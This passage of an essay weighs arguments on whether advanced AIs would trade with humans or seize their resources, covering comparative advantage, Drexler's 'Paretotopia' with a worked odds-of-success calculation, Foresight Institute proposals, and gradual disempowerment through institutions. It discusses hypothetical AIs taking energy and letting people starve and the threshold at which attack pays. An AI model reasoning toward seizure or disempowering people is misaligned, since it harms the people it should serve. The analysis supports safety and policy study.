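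Since AIs can copy themselves, they may run short of computer chips or energy rather than time. If chips are scarce, humans are in a good position, because they don't need chips to live. An AI might pay a person well to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics. If energy is scarce, humans are competitors. A human body uses only about 100 watts, but solar panels on the farmland that feeds one person could produce more than a hundred times as much. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take it and let people starve, but add that a powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors.

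Horses are a discouraging precedent. Americans kept about 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but tractors did it more cheaply, and the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own property, and someone with enough land or shares can live without a wage.

That helps only if nobody takes the land or shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made this objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that comparative advantage describes what two parties gain if they trade, not whether the stronger one would gain more by killing the other and taking its property. The trade-or-seizure example supports his argument. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans can impose losses on an attacker, including by destroying things it wants, and that only an extremely powerful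 AI could ignore those losses. This answer is reasonable while it remains true, but it relies on deterrence as much as on trade.

### Enough for everyone

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced technology could increase resources so much that nearly everyone would prefer a secure share of them to a fight over the whole. This reason for peace doesn't depend on human labour. Drexler calls the prospect "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a "Pareto improvement" if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

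Suppose two powers have 1 unit of resources each, and new technology will raise the total to 2 million. Each power's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what it has, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. If they share equally, each has a satisfaction of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. If one takes everything, it has a satisfaction of ln(2,000,000) ≈ 14.5. If it tries and fails, it keeps only its original unit, for a satisfaction of ln(1) = 0. It should therefore try only if its chance of success is above 13.8/14.5, or about 95%.

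The argument is much weaker for a power whose satisfaction is proportional to its resources, because the required chance of winning falls to about 50%. The AI that collects prime numbers may be such a power, since it can always use another computer. Even the 95% threshold won't protect the weaker side if the stronger side is almost certain to win.

However, abundance does make generosity easier. If a power with all 2 million units gave 2 of them away, its satisfaction would fall by about 0.000001, and the recipient would have twice what it started with. Even a very slight concern for the weak could then keep them comfortable. Hume's gentleness might work better in a world that rich, but the strong would still need to feel some of it.

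*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay Ammann wrote with the AI model Claude, gives several more reasons why powerful AIs might prefer to cooperate. They could expand into space instead of fighting over the Earth. They might treat humans well to show other AIs they were trustworthy. An AI might hesitate to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

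A commenter on the essay objected to the point about space, arguing that algae spread into open water and contested water alike. This is a good objection because an AI that can copy itself may not have to choose between expanding into space and taking the Earth. Expansion protects humans only if fighting them would use up something the AI needs for its other plans.

Ammann thinks cooperation can last if defence is easier than attack, and she guesses that it is. According to another commenter, Drexler argues that verification could help even where attack is easier. If each side can prove that what it is building can only be used for defence, each can build more without alarming the other.

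*Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute, a technology research group, proposes more specific ways to keep cooperation voluntary. The book argues that if everyone can refuse a deal, people will mostly make deals they all expect to gain from, even if they share no values. It favors many powers that check one another over a single power strong enough to impose peace. It recommends contracts that computers carry out automatically, and secure systems that give each program only the permissions its task requires. It predicts that AIs will join these arrangements alongside people.

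Such security would make some kinds of theft harder even for a very clever AI. But it would protect a bank account better than a field of wheat, since an AI with enough robots could take the wheat without breaking any code. The right to refuse a deal also does little to protect someone who will starve without the deal.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Humans could also lose their position without an attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies needed workers and customers. This dependence gave ordinary people some power even where the law gave them little.

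If AIs can do these jobs, that power shrinks. A company that replaces its staff with AIs can charge less than its competitors, who then have to replace theirs too. The government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and has less reason to please anyone else. People who have lost their wages have less money to influence politics, so laws may protect them less, which makes it harder for them to recover their position. This can happen without any AI seeking power, even if each decision makes sense to whoever makes it.

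Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial test of whether a state will serve its people when it depends little on their taxes. Many have been undemocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Its institutions have continued to serve people after becoming less dependent on their taxes. This is some reason for hope, although the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to work in its offices and police its streets.

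One reply to Kulveit and his co-authors is that people could own the companies that replace them, or tax those companies, and live well without working. But shares and taxes depend on a government to enforce them, and if officials, judges and police are mostly AIs, people have fewer ways to stop that government from changing the rules.

Ammann, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests a remedy in a later essay. People often miss deals that would benefit them because finding partners, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps their word takes too much effort. An AI that faithfully represented one person could do much of this work, so millions of people could combine to pay for defences or resist changes that would harm them. This might solve the problem for people who have power but can't organise, but it does less for those with nothing left to bargain with. One commenter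 complained that Ammann had ignored the "intelligence curse", the idea that those who control AI may lose their incentive to invest in people.

She accepts that bargaining doesn't make shares fair. In her example, Alice has 2 units of resources and Bob has 1, and both double every year. Alice always has twice as much, but Bob reaches any level of wealth only a year after she does, so he may not mind.

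That depends on both growing at the same rate. If Bob's resources double only every two years, then after ten years Alice has 2,048 units and Bob has 32. Both have gained throughout, but Alice now has 64 times as much as Bob, and defences that were once strong enough to deter her may no longer be.
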